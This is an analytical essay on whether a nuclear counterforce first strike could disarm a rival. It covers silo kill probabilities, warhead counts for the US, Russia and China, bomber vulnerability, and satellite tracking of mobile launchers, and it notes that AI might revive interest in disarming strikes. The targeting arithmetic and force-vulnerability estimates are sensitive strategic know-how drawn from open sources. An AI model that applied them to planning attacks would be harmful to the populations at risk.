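# Counterforce First Strikes and the Prospect of a Decisive Strategic Advantage

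## What is a disarming strike, and what must it achieve?

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Attacks on cities, industry and population are called countervalue, so the same missile is a counterforce weapon when aimed at a silo in Montana and a countervalue weapon when aimed at Chicago. Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on the threat to cities, because a government that expects to lose its own cities in reply has little to gain from using nuclear weapons first, however much damage it could do. A disarming strike is an attempt to escape that threat through a counterforce first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in any way that matters. Strategists also call it a "splendid first strike".

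First strikes can be pre-emptive or preventive, depending on the attacker's motive. A pre-emptive attacker strikes because an enemy attack seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's conventional attack in June 1967, which destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive attacker strikes because the enemy will be stronger later, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor while Iraq was still far from having a bomb. A preventive attacker can choose a time when the enemy is not expecting an attack, whereas a pre-emptive attacker faces an enemy that is already on guard.

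A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Britain, for example, keeps one missile submarine at sea at all times, carrying about 40 warheads according to *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly count (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). That submarine could still fire even if an enemy destroyed every base in Britain. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have a second-strike capability, so neither gains by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached it by the late 1960s.

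Damage limitation is a more modest aim than disarming. It means destroying part of an enemy's arsenal to reduce retaliation, without expecting to prevent it entirely. An attacker that destroyed 200 of the 300 missiles pointed at it would have limited the damage, but would still lose cities. That would be a good result for damage limitation but a catastrophe for an attacker that was counting on disarming its enemy. People arguing about counterforce often switch from one standard to the other as if they were nearly the same.

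### Why survivors count for more than totals

Deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack, which can be a tiny part of the arsenal. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that each newer Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, probably with four warheads apiece. That makes 64 warheads per boat, each with a yield of about 100 kilotons, some six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. An attacker that destroyed 98.5 per cent of Russia's stockpile of about 4,400 warheads but missed one of these boats would still face all 64 of its warheads. Conversely, adding a thousand warheads to depots at known locations would give Russia very little protection against being disarmed.

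Different weapons survive attack in different ways. Silos are fixed, and their locations are known. Concrete, steel and distance from other silos protect them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found that the silos in China's three new desert fields are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would have to aim at each one separately. A missile can also leave its silo before the attack lands. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, considers American silos vulnerable because they are fixed, but notes that crews can launch the missiles within minutes.

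A mobile launcher, a truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile, survives by moving and hiding. It is much easier to destroy than a silo when parked in its garrison. A missile submarine is also an easy target at the pier, but it is nearly impossible to hit if the attacker doesn't know where it is. So the share of a submarine fleet at sea is a better guide to how much of it would survive a first strike than the fleet's size.

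Bombers are vulnerable on the ground and survive a strike by taking off before it arrives. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers on the ground at two air bases. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to one base in the far east of the country and dispersed its other heavy bombers.

The table gives the latest estimates for the three largest arsenals. The warhead totals and the Chinese launcher counts are from Kristensen and Korda. Kristensen and colleagues (2026) divide Russia's land-based missiles between silos and trucks in the table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives the American patrol figure.

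| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 450 (400 hold missiles) | 126 | 343 (many may be empty) |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | none | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
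| Share usually at sea | 57–71% (8 to 10 boats) | uncertain; about 11 boats are out of refit | often one boat, sometimes none |

The American figures are the most reliable of these, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also counts 12 of the 14 submarines as operational when two are in overhaul. Russia stopped supplying data on its forces under the New START treaty after September 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so outside estimates will become less accurate. The number of Russian submarines out of refit is only an upper bound on the number at sea.

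China's silo figures are the hardest to interpret. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in the new fields. Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but they note that this does not prove that none took place. An attacker would also have trouble telling which silos were loaded, and would need about as many warheads to attack a silo that might be full as one that is. China also has some 300 launchers for the DF-26, a truck-borne missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. Perhaps a third of them have a nuclear role. The missiles cannot reach the American mainland, but they can reach Guam and American bases in Northeast Asia, so an attacker that cared about its forces and allies in the region would have to find these launchers too.

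### The requirements

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to do six things at nearly the same time.

1. Destroy the fixed sites: silos, air bases, submarine piers, warhead depots and command posts. Even at a single warhead per silo, China's 343 would use up a quarter of the roughly 1,370 warheads that the United States has on ballistic missiles.
2. Find the mobile launchers wherever they happen to be that hour, and hit them before they move again.
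3. Find every submarine at sea that is able to fire, and sink it before it does.
4. Forestall launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a victim with good sensors may launch on warning, that is, fire its missiles after the sensors report an attack and before the warheads land. The attacker would have to arrive sooner, go unseen, or break the nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, command posts, communications and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order a response.
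5. Stop the missiles that get away, with missile defences.
6. Persuade a leader to order all this, on the strength of estimates that nobody can test in advance.

The target list is so demanding because the attacker must hit everything on it at nearly the same time. Sinking a submarine or striking the silos would warn the remaining submarine and silo crews that a war has begun. The attacker therefore can't work through the list in order of difficulty, as air forces usually do in conventional wars.

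The requirements depend on one another, though, so the attacker need not meet each one perfectly. If its defences could reliably stop ten missiles, it could miss a few mobile launchers. If the victim's leaders could not send an order for several hours, it would have that much longer to hunt. Those who think a disarming strike feasible tend to rely on such combinations, so a critic who shows only that some mobile launchers would escape the first salvo has not fully answered them. But the last requirement depends on all the others, because a leader would need to believe the whole chain of estimates, including those about defences and command systems that no one has ever tried against a real opponent.

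### How alert levels change the target list

The targets an arsenal presents depend on how ready its weapons are on the day of the attack. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes. Its bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons. About 200 bomber weapons are probably in storage at the air bases, and crews would need hours or days to load them. Russia's almost 1,800 shorter-range warheads are also in storage. An attacker that surprised Russia on an ordinary day could therefore hope to destroy the bombers and many warheads in their bunkers, but it would have only minutes to destroy the missiles before Russia could launch them.

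China, by contrast, stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, most of them in regional depots and a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains. In peacetime, the depots and the roads and railways out of them would be among the most valuable targets in the country. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed four of China's six missile submarines at their base on Hainan and the other two at a shipyard, so it seems an attacker that day would not have had to find any at sea.

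A crisis would undo much of this. Kristensen and colleagues describe six alert stages, drawn from studies of Chinese military writing. Missile bases start at everyday readiness, then tighten security and speed up launch preparations, and then bring their crews and air defences to full readiness. At the fourth stage, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order comes. A preparatory order then sends mobile units to their launch sites, and the last stage is the launch order itself. During this process, the warheads would have to travel from the depots to the missile brigades. As weapons leave their fixed sites, an attacker would have to find them before striking them.

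Kristensen and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that an attack could catch China's missiles without warheads, because an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit them. They also say it would be impossible, even for a large nuclear power, to stop every launcher in China's mountain tunnels from retaliating. They know the force well, but they don't support this judgement with a model of an attack. The point about tension seems right for most wars one can imagine, but it is weaker for a preventive attack, because the attacker would have strong reason to avoid a crisis beforehand.

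It is unclear how far China still keeps to the old posture. Its missile units now practise what the Pentagon calls "high alert duty". Some American officials say privately that its submarines carry nuclear weapons on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. But Kristensen and colleagues think Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including the leaders of the Rocket Force, makes him less likely to hand warheads to the military in normal times.

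The attacker's target list is shortest when relations are calm, which is also when a leader has the least reason to start a nuclear war. By the time the reason seems pressing, the other side's submarines have sailed and its missile trucks have left their garrisons. If leaders on either side believe this, they may feel pressure to strike at the first sign of a crisis, before the other side disperses its forces.

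### From Wohlstetter to the present

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, did more than anyone to define the problem in its modern form. In the early 1950s he led a study of the overseas bases from which American bombers were to attack the Soviet Union, and concluded that a surprise attack could destroy much of the force on the ground. His 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" argued more generally that a retaliatory force must do six things: operate steadily in peacetime at a bearable cost, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and other protection. Much of what an attacker must do is prevent the other side's force from doing these things.

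Herman Kahn, a colleague at RAND, also considered the attacker's side, and writers usually credit him with the phrase "splendid first strike". His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) is better remembered for arguing that nuclear wars could differ greatly in how bad they were, and for its notorious table of outcomes ranging from 2 million to 160 million American dead. If that is right, destroying even part of the enemy's force is worth a great deal, which remains the core of the case for damage limitation. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House and Pentagon staff sketched a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's few long-range weapons. It looked feasible on paper, but they could not rule out millions of American deaths, and President Kennedy did not adopt it.

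The opening closed as the Soviet Union put missiles in silos and submarines. In 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had announced that the United States would aim first at Soviet forces, but within a few years he was measuring American strength by its ability to destroy Soviet society after absorbing an attack. In the 1970s Soviet missiles with many accurate warheads seemed to threaten America's own silos. Critics warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a state's arsenal can be disarmed because its countermeasures have not caught up. American submarines were never in much danger, so at most one part of the force was vulnerable. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, where a state can disarm its nuclear rivals but they cannot disarm it. They based this on a model of a surprise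 American attack on a Russian force that had decayed badly since the Cold War.

Artificial intelligence has revived interest in disarming strikes for two reasons. Finding missile-carrying trucks and submarines is largely a matter of picking faint signals out of enormous amounts of sensor data, and software that did this well enough could expose weapons that have survived by hiding. AI might also speed up weapons research, so that one state pulls ahead faster than its rivals can respond and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate them all.

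## Can silos and air bases be destroyed?

An attacker knows where the silos and air bases are, so destroying a silo depends on whether a warhead would land close enough and detonate. For most of the Cold War, too few warheads would have done both. The claim that this has changed is probably the best-supported part of the case for a disarming strike, though it applies only to weapons at fixed locations.

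### Hardness, yield and accuracy

A silo is a concrete and steel tube sunk in the ground under a heavy lid. Silos are usually destroyed by the shock wave from a nearby explosion, so engineers rate their hardness by the overpressure they can withstand. Overpressure is the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, measured here in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi will flatten an ordinary house. Estimates for American Minuteman silos are usually around 2,000 psi.

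The lethal radius is the distance within which a given warhead destroys a given silo. It grows slowly with the warhead's yield, or explosive energy. Glaser and Fetter explain in *Counterforce Revisited* that the distance at which a blast produces a given pressure increases with the cube root of the yield, so doubling the lethal radius takes eight times the yield. Hardening a silo shrinks the radius. Leitenberg (1985) noted that strengthening silos from 300 to 2,000 psi could cancel a missile's counterforce value. The lethal radius is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the pressure a silo can withstand, so that change cuts it by nearly half.

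Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. The textbook formula for the chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / circular error)²)

If the lethal radius equals the circular error, half the warheads land close enough to destroy the silo, so the kill probability is 0.5. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so halving the circular error helps the attacker as much as doubling the lethal radius, which requires eight times the yield. This is why improvements in guidance did more to make silos vulnerable than improvements in warhead design.

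If the lethal radius is 200 metres and the circular error is 100 metres, the ratio is two, the exponent is four, and a warhead that arrives and works destroys the silo with probability 0.94. A reliability of 90 per cent lowers that probability to 0.84. If two warheads are aimed at each silo and succeed or fail independently, both fail about 2.4 per cent of the time, so an attack on 300 silos would leave about seven intact.

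| Lethal radius ÷ circular error | One warhead that arrives and works | One warhead, 90% reliable | Two warheads, 90% reliable | Silos left out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.976 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 3 |
| Perfect accuracy | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 3 |

Raising the ratio from one to two reduces the number of surviving silos by more than 80. Going from three to perfect accuracy makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining silos survive only because both warheads aimed at them malfunctioned. Past that point, the attacker needs more reliable missiles, or more of them. The defender can lower the ratio by hardening its silos. If the silos in the example had been rated at 300 psi and were rebuilt to withstand 2,000, the ratio would fall from two to just over one, and the kill probability of an arriving warhead would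 fall from 0.94 to about 0.54.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two warheads fail independently. If they shared every cause of failure, the second would add nothing and 47 silos would survive instead of seven. The real number would lie somewhere in between, because two warheads on one missile share its booster and a design flaw can affect a whole class of weapon. The circular error also measures only how widely warheads scatter around their average point of impact. If a guidance error shifts that average by 100 metres, the second warhead will tend to miss on the same side as the first. The United States test-fires its land-based missiles from California to the Marshall Islands, but the wartime route to Russia crosses the Arctic, and nobody has launched hundreds of missiles along it. *ICBM vulnerability*, a review in the *American Journal of Physics*, examined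 such uncertainties at length but still concluded that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s.

### The 2006 model of a strike on Russia

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD*, ran this kind of calculation for Russia's entire long-range force. They chose Russia as the hardest case because its arsenal was the largest after America's. In their model, an attack with 2,890 nuclear weapons on 799 targets, three to four per target on average, could destroy all of Russia's silos, mobile missiles, bombers and missile submarines. Analysts had used the same type of model during the Cold War to show that a disarming strike was impossible.

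Besides accuracy, the inputs included the assumptions that the attack came when Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile missiles in garrison and its bombers crowded onto a few runways. American forces were fully ready, Russia did not notice them preparing, and it failed to launch before the first warheads landed. James Wirtz, of the Naval Postgraduate School, objected that these assumptions determined the outcome in advance. His letter appears in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), along with the authors' reply. If Russia were given the same advantages, Wirtz wrote, the model would demonstrate Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving.

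Lieber and Press replied that they had tested how much their result depended on the accuracy and reliability of American weapons. They also rejected Wirtz's claim that the attack would use up nearly the whole American arsenal, saying that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would remain available immediately and more than 1,000 within days. They conceded that Russia could reduce its vulnerability by raising its alert level, sending a few submarines to sea and dispersing some mobile missiles. But they expected this remedy to fail before long, because Russian submarine crews rarely patrolled and were losing their skills while American sensors improved. So even by their account, the accuracy of American warheads was enough to disarm Russia only while its submarines and mobile missiles, like its silos, remained fixed targets.

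*Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's arsenal, disputed the factual basis for the claim of nuclear primacy. It appeared on the site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. In a shorter letter, reproduced by Stanford's security centre CISAC, Podvig singled out the evidence that Russia's force had "sharply deteriorated": 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers than the Soviet Union had at its end, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines. Such figures show how many targets remain, but they are poor evidence of whether the remaining weapons work or how many are away from base on a given day.

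The 2006 article's forecast has held up poorly. It predicted that the balance would keep shifting towards the United States and called China's modernisation "glacial". By 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Russia had put a larger share of its warheads on mobile missiles and was building quieter submarines. Tom Sauer, another critic in the 2007 exchange, put China's stockpile at 80 to 130 warheads, only 30 of them usable at intercontinental range; it is now about 620. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, Frank von Hippel (2017) noted that Lieber and Press had begun to write more cautiously, describing a trend towards vulnerability rather than an accomplished fact, and suggested that these changes might be the reason.

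### Old missiles against new ones

The later work isolates the effect of accuracy better because it compares two generations of American weapons against the same hypothetical targets. The figures here come from *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (Lieber and Press, January 2018), a shorter version for physicists of their 2017 paper, *The New Era of Counterforce*. Lieber and Press estimate that in 1985 the largest warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, and a submarine-launched warhead had less than a 10 per cent chance. The modern figures are about 75 per cent for the land-based missile and about 80 per cent for the best submarine warhead. Submarine weapons improved more because crews can now determine the submarine's position precisely before firing.

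They then imagined 200 hardened silos with two warheads aimed at each. The 1985 force would have left 42 standing, as the independence rule predicts (0.46 squared, times 200). A comparable modern strike, they write, "could destroy every hardened silo". The kill probabilities alone do not support that, because two shots at 80 per cent would leave eight silos, and two at 75 per cent would leave twelve or thirteen. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief summarising the same research, gives the submarine warhead a kill probability of about 90 per cent, which would still leave two.

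To reach zero, the attacker needs more help, and Lieber and Press describe two technologies that could provide it. The first is a fuse that adjusts the height of the explosion in flight to compensate for a warhead that is falling short or long. More than half the warheads on American submarines have too small a yield to threaten silos without this fuse, and Lieber and Press calculate that it more than doubles the submarine fleet's counterforce capability. The second is rapid retargeting, which lets controllers who see a missile fail assign its targets to one held in reserve. American launch centres and submarines have had equipment to do this in minutes since the 1990s and early 2000s, though Lieber and Press say they don't know whether war plans use it. Retargeting can't help when a warhead fails to explode, because nobody would find out until it was due to land. Replacement warheads also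 arrive later than the originals would have, and by then the silo crews have strong reason to launch.

For decades planners thought that attackers couldn't make up for unreliable missiles by aiming more warheads at each silo, because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another. Radiation, heat and blast can destroy a second warhead that follows too closely, so the two must arrive some seconds apart. But an explosion near the ground also throws up a cloud of debris within seconds, and even small particles can wreck a fast-moving warhead. That left time for perhaps two warheads per silo, and a third or fourth added little.

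Greater accuracy weakens this constraint. Dust from the first explosion protects a silo only if the warhead arrives but explodes too far away to destroy it. According to a summary by Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, about a quarter of the 1985 land-based warheads would have missed in this way, and virtually none would today. An attacker could therefore assign three or four warheads to a silo and get real benefit from each. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, three per silo would leave fewer than two silos out of 200, again if the failures are independent. The argument seems sound for a single silo, but it is less clear for a field of silos attacked all at once, where dust from one explosion may drift across the approach to the next silo. American planners took that effect seriously enough in 1982 to propose packing 100 missiles close together so that the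 first explosions would shield the survivors, but Congress refused to fund the plan.

Lieber and Press acknowledge that these results come from a targeting model. The model leaves out the skill of the attacking crews, the quality of the intelligence and the chance that the victim launches on warning. They regard it as better evidence of a trend than of any particular arsenal's vulnerability, and it strongly supports the trend.

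### Fewer deaths?

Lieber and Press (2016) argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that accurate, low-yield strikes "would create virtually no radioactive fallout" and so vastly reduce deaths. A warhead that lands very close to its target can destroy it with a much smaller explosion. If it goes off high enough that the fireball doesn't draw up soil, it produces little of the radioactive dust that, in a traditional counterforce attack, would drift downwind and kill people far from any silo. *Just and unjust nuclear deterrence* also pairs the "accuracy revolution" with a "low-yield revolution" in American strategic warheads. If they are right, this weakens one of the oldest restraints on a first strike, which is that even a successful one would be a massacre.

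A low-casualty strike would kill or injure far fewer people than older plans would have. In a letter, Wirtz cites a Cold War estimate that attacking Soviet strategic forces with 4,108 warheads would kill or injure between 25 and 54 million people. Wirtz puts the 2006 scenario, in which the modeled strike disarmed Russia, near the low end of that range, so it was not a low-casualty strike.

It would be hard to make a strike both low-yield and fast. The smallest yield of any American nuclear weapon is about 300 tons of TNT. By the cube-root rule, its lethal radius is about a seventh of a 100-kiloton warhead's, so an attacker who needed a circular error of 100 metres with the larger weapon would need about 14 metres with the smaller one. A guided bomb can be that accurate, but an aircraft has to carry it to the target, which takes hours and risks detection. The United States also has a submarine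 warhead of a few kilotons, apparently in small numbers. Lieber and Press urged the United States to retain and develop weapons that combine high accuracy, flexible yield and prompt delivery. With the present arsenal, at least, such a strike looks plausible against a few North Korean bunkers, but not against several hundred Russian or Chinese silos within half an hour.

### Silos by the hundred

In 2018 Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted the technical point about silos but thought it mattered little. They wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a significant fraction of their weapons in silos, and that both had known about the danger for decades, which was one reason they also had submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. In a letter published with theirs, the physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that the argument had not established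 a serious threat to submarines. James Acton, a nuclear-policy analyst, had made a similar reply in 2010, saying there might be a case for better counterforce weapons if the United States ever faced a small arsenal made up purely of silo-based missiles. Lieber and Press responded to Carr and MacDonald that accurate warheads also threaten the hardened shelters where many countries keep aircraft and mobile missiles, the reinforced bunkers where they store warheads, and the hardened command posts from which they direct their forces.

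China's new silo fields have since changed this dispute by increasing the number of warheads an attacker would need. Even as silos become easier to destroy, an attacker must still use warheads on each one. China has 23 silos outside the new fields, which would take 46 warheads at two per silo. Attacking all 343 would take 686, half of what the United States now has on ballistic missiles, and using three per silo would take three-quarters. Even with three per silo, if each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, about three silos would be expected to survive. At two warheads per silo, adding Russia's 126 silos brings the total for both countries to 938, not counting any warheads for air bases, submarine piers or missile garrisons. The United States could load more warheads from its reserve now that New START has expired, although this would take time and others might see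 it happening.

Empty silos increase the number of warheads an attacker needs for each missile it destroys. If only about 100 of China's 320 new silos hold missiles, aiming two warheads at every silo would use more than six for each missile destroyed. The United States once planned to use the same tactic against the Soviet Union. Under a scheme of the late 1970s, it would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that a Soviet attacker would have to hit every shelter. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a history from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, says the shelters needed viewing ports in their roofs so that Soviet satellites could confirm that the United States wasn't hiding extra missiles. The Reagan administration dropped the scheme in 1981. China has no treaty obligation to open its silos to inspection, and can at no extra cost keep an attacker unsure which ones hold missiles.

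Lieber and Press, the two authors most closely associated with counterforce, recognize that a second large rival increases the number of warheads it requires. Their *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) suggests that the United States might avoid a new arms competition by rethinking its core nuclear missions, including its prohibition on deliberately targeting civilians. Threatening cities would take far fewer warheads than assigning one to every silo in two countries.

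### Conventional weapons and deep bunkers

Conventional weapons might in time ease the shortage of warheads. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* predicts that silos will become more vulnerable to precise conventional attack over the medium term. Lieber and Press are more sceptical. The most powerful American conventional bomb releases the energy of 3 to 5 tons of TNT and must hit a hardened target directly, which jamming, air defences or bad weather could prevent. The smallest nuclear option is 60 to 100 times as powerful. By the cube-root rule, that gives it only four or five times the lethal radius, but Lieber and Press consider this margin critical when the attacker has to destroy every target.

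Their broader conclusion that accuracy has "negated" hardening holds better for silos than for tunnels. In 2005, Glaser and Fetter cited a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that potential American adversaries had some 10,000 hard and deeply buried sites, about 1,400 of them with a known or suspected strategic role. A defender can dig tunnels too deep for even a high-yield warhead that burrows before exploding to destroy. China's central warhead store, inside the Qinling mountains, is presumably such a target, although weapons trapped there could not be fired until someone dug them out.

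Attackers can target a fixed site only if they know about it. Glaser and Fetter note that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found that American bombing had missed most of the sites for weapons of mass destruction. The 2003 war opened with four one-ton bombs dropped on a bunker thought to contain Saddam Hussein, but inspectors later found no underground facility there. Silos are hard to hide during construction, so such errors are more likely with depots and command posts.

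### Bombers on the ground

Aircraft are much easier to destroy than silos. A few psi of overpressure will wreck a parked bomber, so a single 100-kiloton warhead could destroy every aircraft on a typical base without landing very close to any of them. Crews can protect bombers by dispersing them to other airfields or keeping some in the air, but both are expensive, and American bombers have not been kept ready to take off within minutes since 1991.

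Ukraine's raid of June 2025 showed that an attacker may not need nuclear weapons or even missiles to destroy bombers on the ground. The Ukrainian security service launched 117 small drones, by its own count, from trucks smuggled into Russia and parked near several air bases. The drones destroyed bombers at Olenya, in the Arctic, and at Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Kyiv claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95s as lost. These losses matter most here because the other bombers destroyed were medium-range Tu-22s. About nine in ten of Russia's 65 to 70 long-range bombers survived, apparently including all of the newer Tu-160s.

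The raid is good evidence that distance and air defences may not protect aircraft parked in the open, even in a country that has been at war for three years. Radars built to detect missiles also give no warning of drones launched from just outside the fence. But by Ukraine's account the operation took 18 months to prepare, and an attack on another base, in the far east, apparently failed when a truck caught fire. Seven Tu-95s was an excellent result for Ukraine, which wanted to reduce the number of cruise missiles falling on its cities. An attacker trying to disarm Russia would have needed to destroy all the bombers at the same moment as the silos, and the drones posed no threat to the silos. Russia's decision to gather most of the remaining Tu-95s at one distant base makes sense against Ukrainian drones, but it means an enemy with ballistic missiles could destroy most of the Tu-95 fleet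 with one or two warheads.

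## Can mobile launchers be found?

Russia has 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and China has 132. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007), a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts the lethal radius of a 100-kiloton warhead against a typical launcher at almost 2.9 kilometres. A warhead that missed by a kilometre or two would still wreck the launcher, so the success of a strike depends on finding the launchers and hardly at all on accuracy.

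To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher rather than a lorry or a decoy, track it as it drives and stops, and land a warhead near it before it has gone too far. Lieber and Press (2017) call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy. If an enemy learns to do all four, a force can go from safe to defenceless almost overnight, and its owner may not know.

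Tracking one launcher is much easier than tracking all of them. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) criticizes the debate for mostly considering a single sensor following a single truck. Some launchers will always be out of sight when a leader has to decide whether to strike, so the attacker would need to have tracked the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, through darkness and bad weather.

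### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t after the last sighting could be anywhere within a distance vt of where it was seen. The attacker therefore has to cover an area of π(vt)², which quadruples if either the speed or the time doubles. The time runs until the warhead lands, so it includes the age of the last image, the time the leader takes to decide and the missile's flight time.

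The table assumes a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, China's speed limit on minor roads in flat country. It uses Li's figure of about 16.5 square kilometres per warhead, which allows for overlap.

| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance | Area | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads if the launcher keeps to one known road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 310 km² | 19 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 76 | 7 |
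| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 304 | 14 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 km² | 1,216 | 28 |

Most real cases lie between the last two columns. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that destroying a launcher would take up to a dozen warheads if it is on a single road, and several dozen or more if the crew can choose among roads or drive off them.

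Li applied the same reasoning to 20 Chinese DF-31 launchers already moving on roads of average density for China. American submarines would attack from 4,000 kilometres away, with missiles that would arrive in 14 minutes. Destroying each launcher would take two warheads if it drove at 20 kilometres an hour, eight at 40 and about 40 at 90. A very dense road network would double those numbers. Even in the worst case, at 80 warheads per launcher, the attack would need 1,600, fewer than the 1,632 warheads of the relevant type that American submarines then had. Li concluded that driving would not save the launchers if the United States knew where they were at the start.

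China's larger force has changed that result. Against 132 launchers moving at 40 kilometres an hour, the same formula gives a requirement of 1,056 to 2,112 warheads, and the United States has roughly 1,370 on ballistic missiles. At 20 kilometres an hour the requirement falls to between 264 and 528, but adding two warheads for each Chinese silo brings the total to between 950 and 1,214, which would leave little for Russia.

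Better satellites can shorten the delay before launch but not the flight itself. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new targets after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the link. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre after release, about ten minutes into the flight. So even an attacker that watched every launcher until it fired its own missiles would have to allow for the launchers driving for another 15 minutes or more.

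### What each kind of satellite can see

Revisit time is the interval between one observation of a place and the next. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that photograph objects as small as half a metre. According to Fetter and Sankaran, they can observe any one target an average of six times a day. If the observations were evenly spaced, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres between them. Planet plans to provide 30 observations a day, which would cut that distance to 32 kilometres.

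Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and land areas have both about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Satellite cameras could have seen all four at once in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. An attacker relying on cameras would rarely have a current picture of a whole force, even if the force never moved.

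Imaging radar works at night and through cloud. It builds a detailed picture by combining echoes collected as the satellite moves along its orbit, so it works best on stationary objects. It loses detail when it scans a wide area. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in the frequency of their echoes as they approach or recede. It can search more ground, but it misses trucks that are parked or driving at right angles to the beam.

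Other satellites locate radio transmitters by triangulation. Crews can make this harder by using land lines or very short transmissions, and Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. That leaves radar as the only means of watching a large country continuously, and most of the technical dispute is about how many radar satellites this would take.

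### How many radar satellites?

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined several designs for a military radar satellite constellation. Fetter and Sankaran report that the most capable design, with 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20 to 40 per cent of the time. In moving-target mode, under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Imaging an area 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, at about $1 billion for each one added.

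Lieber and Press also analysed a constellation of 21 radar satellites in 2017, as part of their case that remote sensing is eroding concealment. The Stanton proposal argues that they gave too little weight to the gaps in its coverage, which recur and last tens of minutes. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can drive tens of kilometres during a gap and hide until the next one. Average coverage can therefore be misleading, because a system that watches a road 90 per cent of the time will miss every move if the crew drives only in the other 10 per cent. The proposal calls these findings tentative, but the point about gaps follows from the geometry and seems right.

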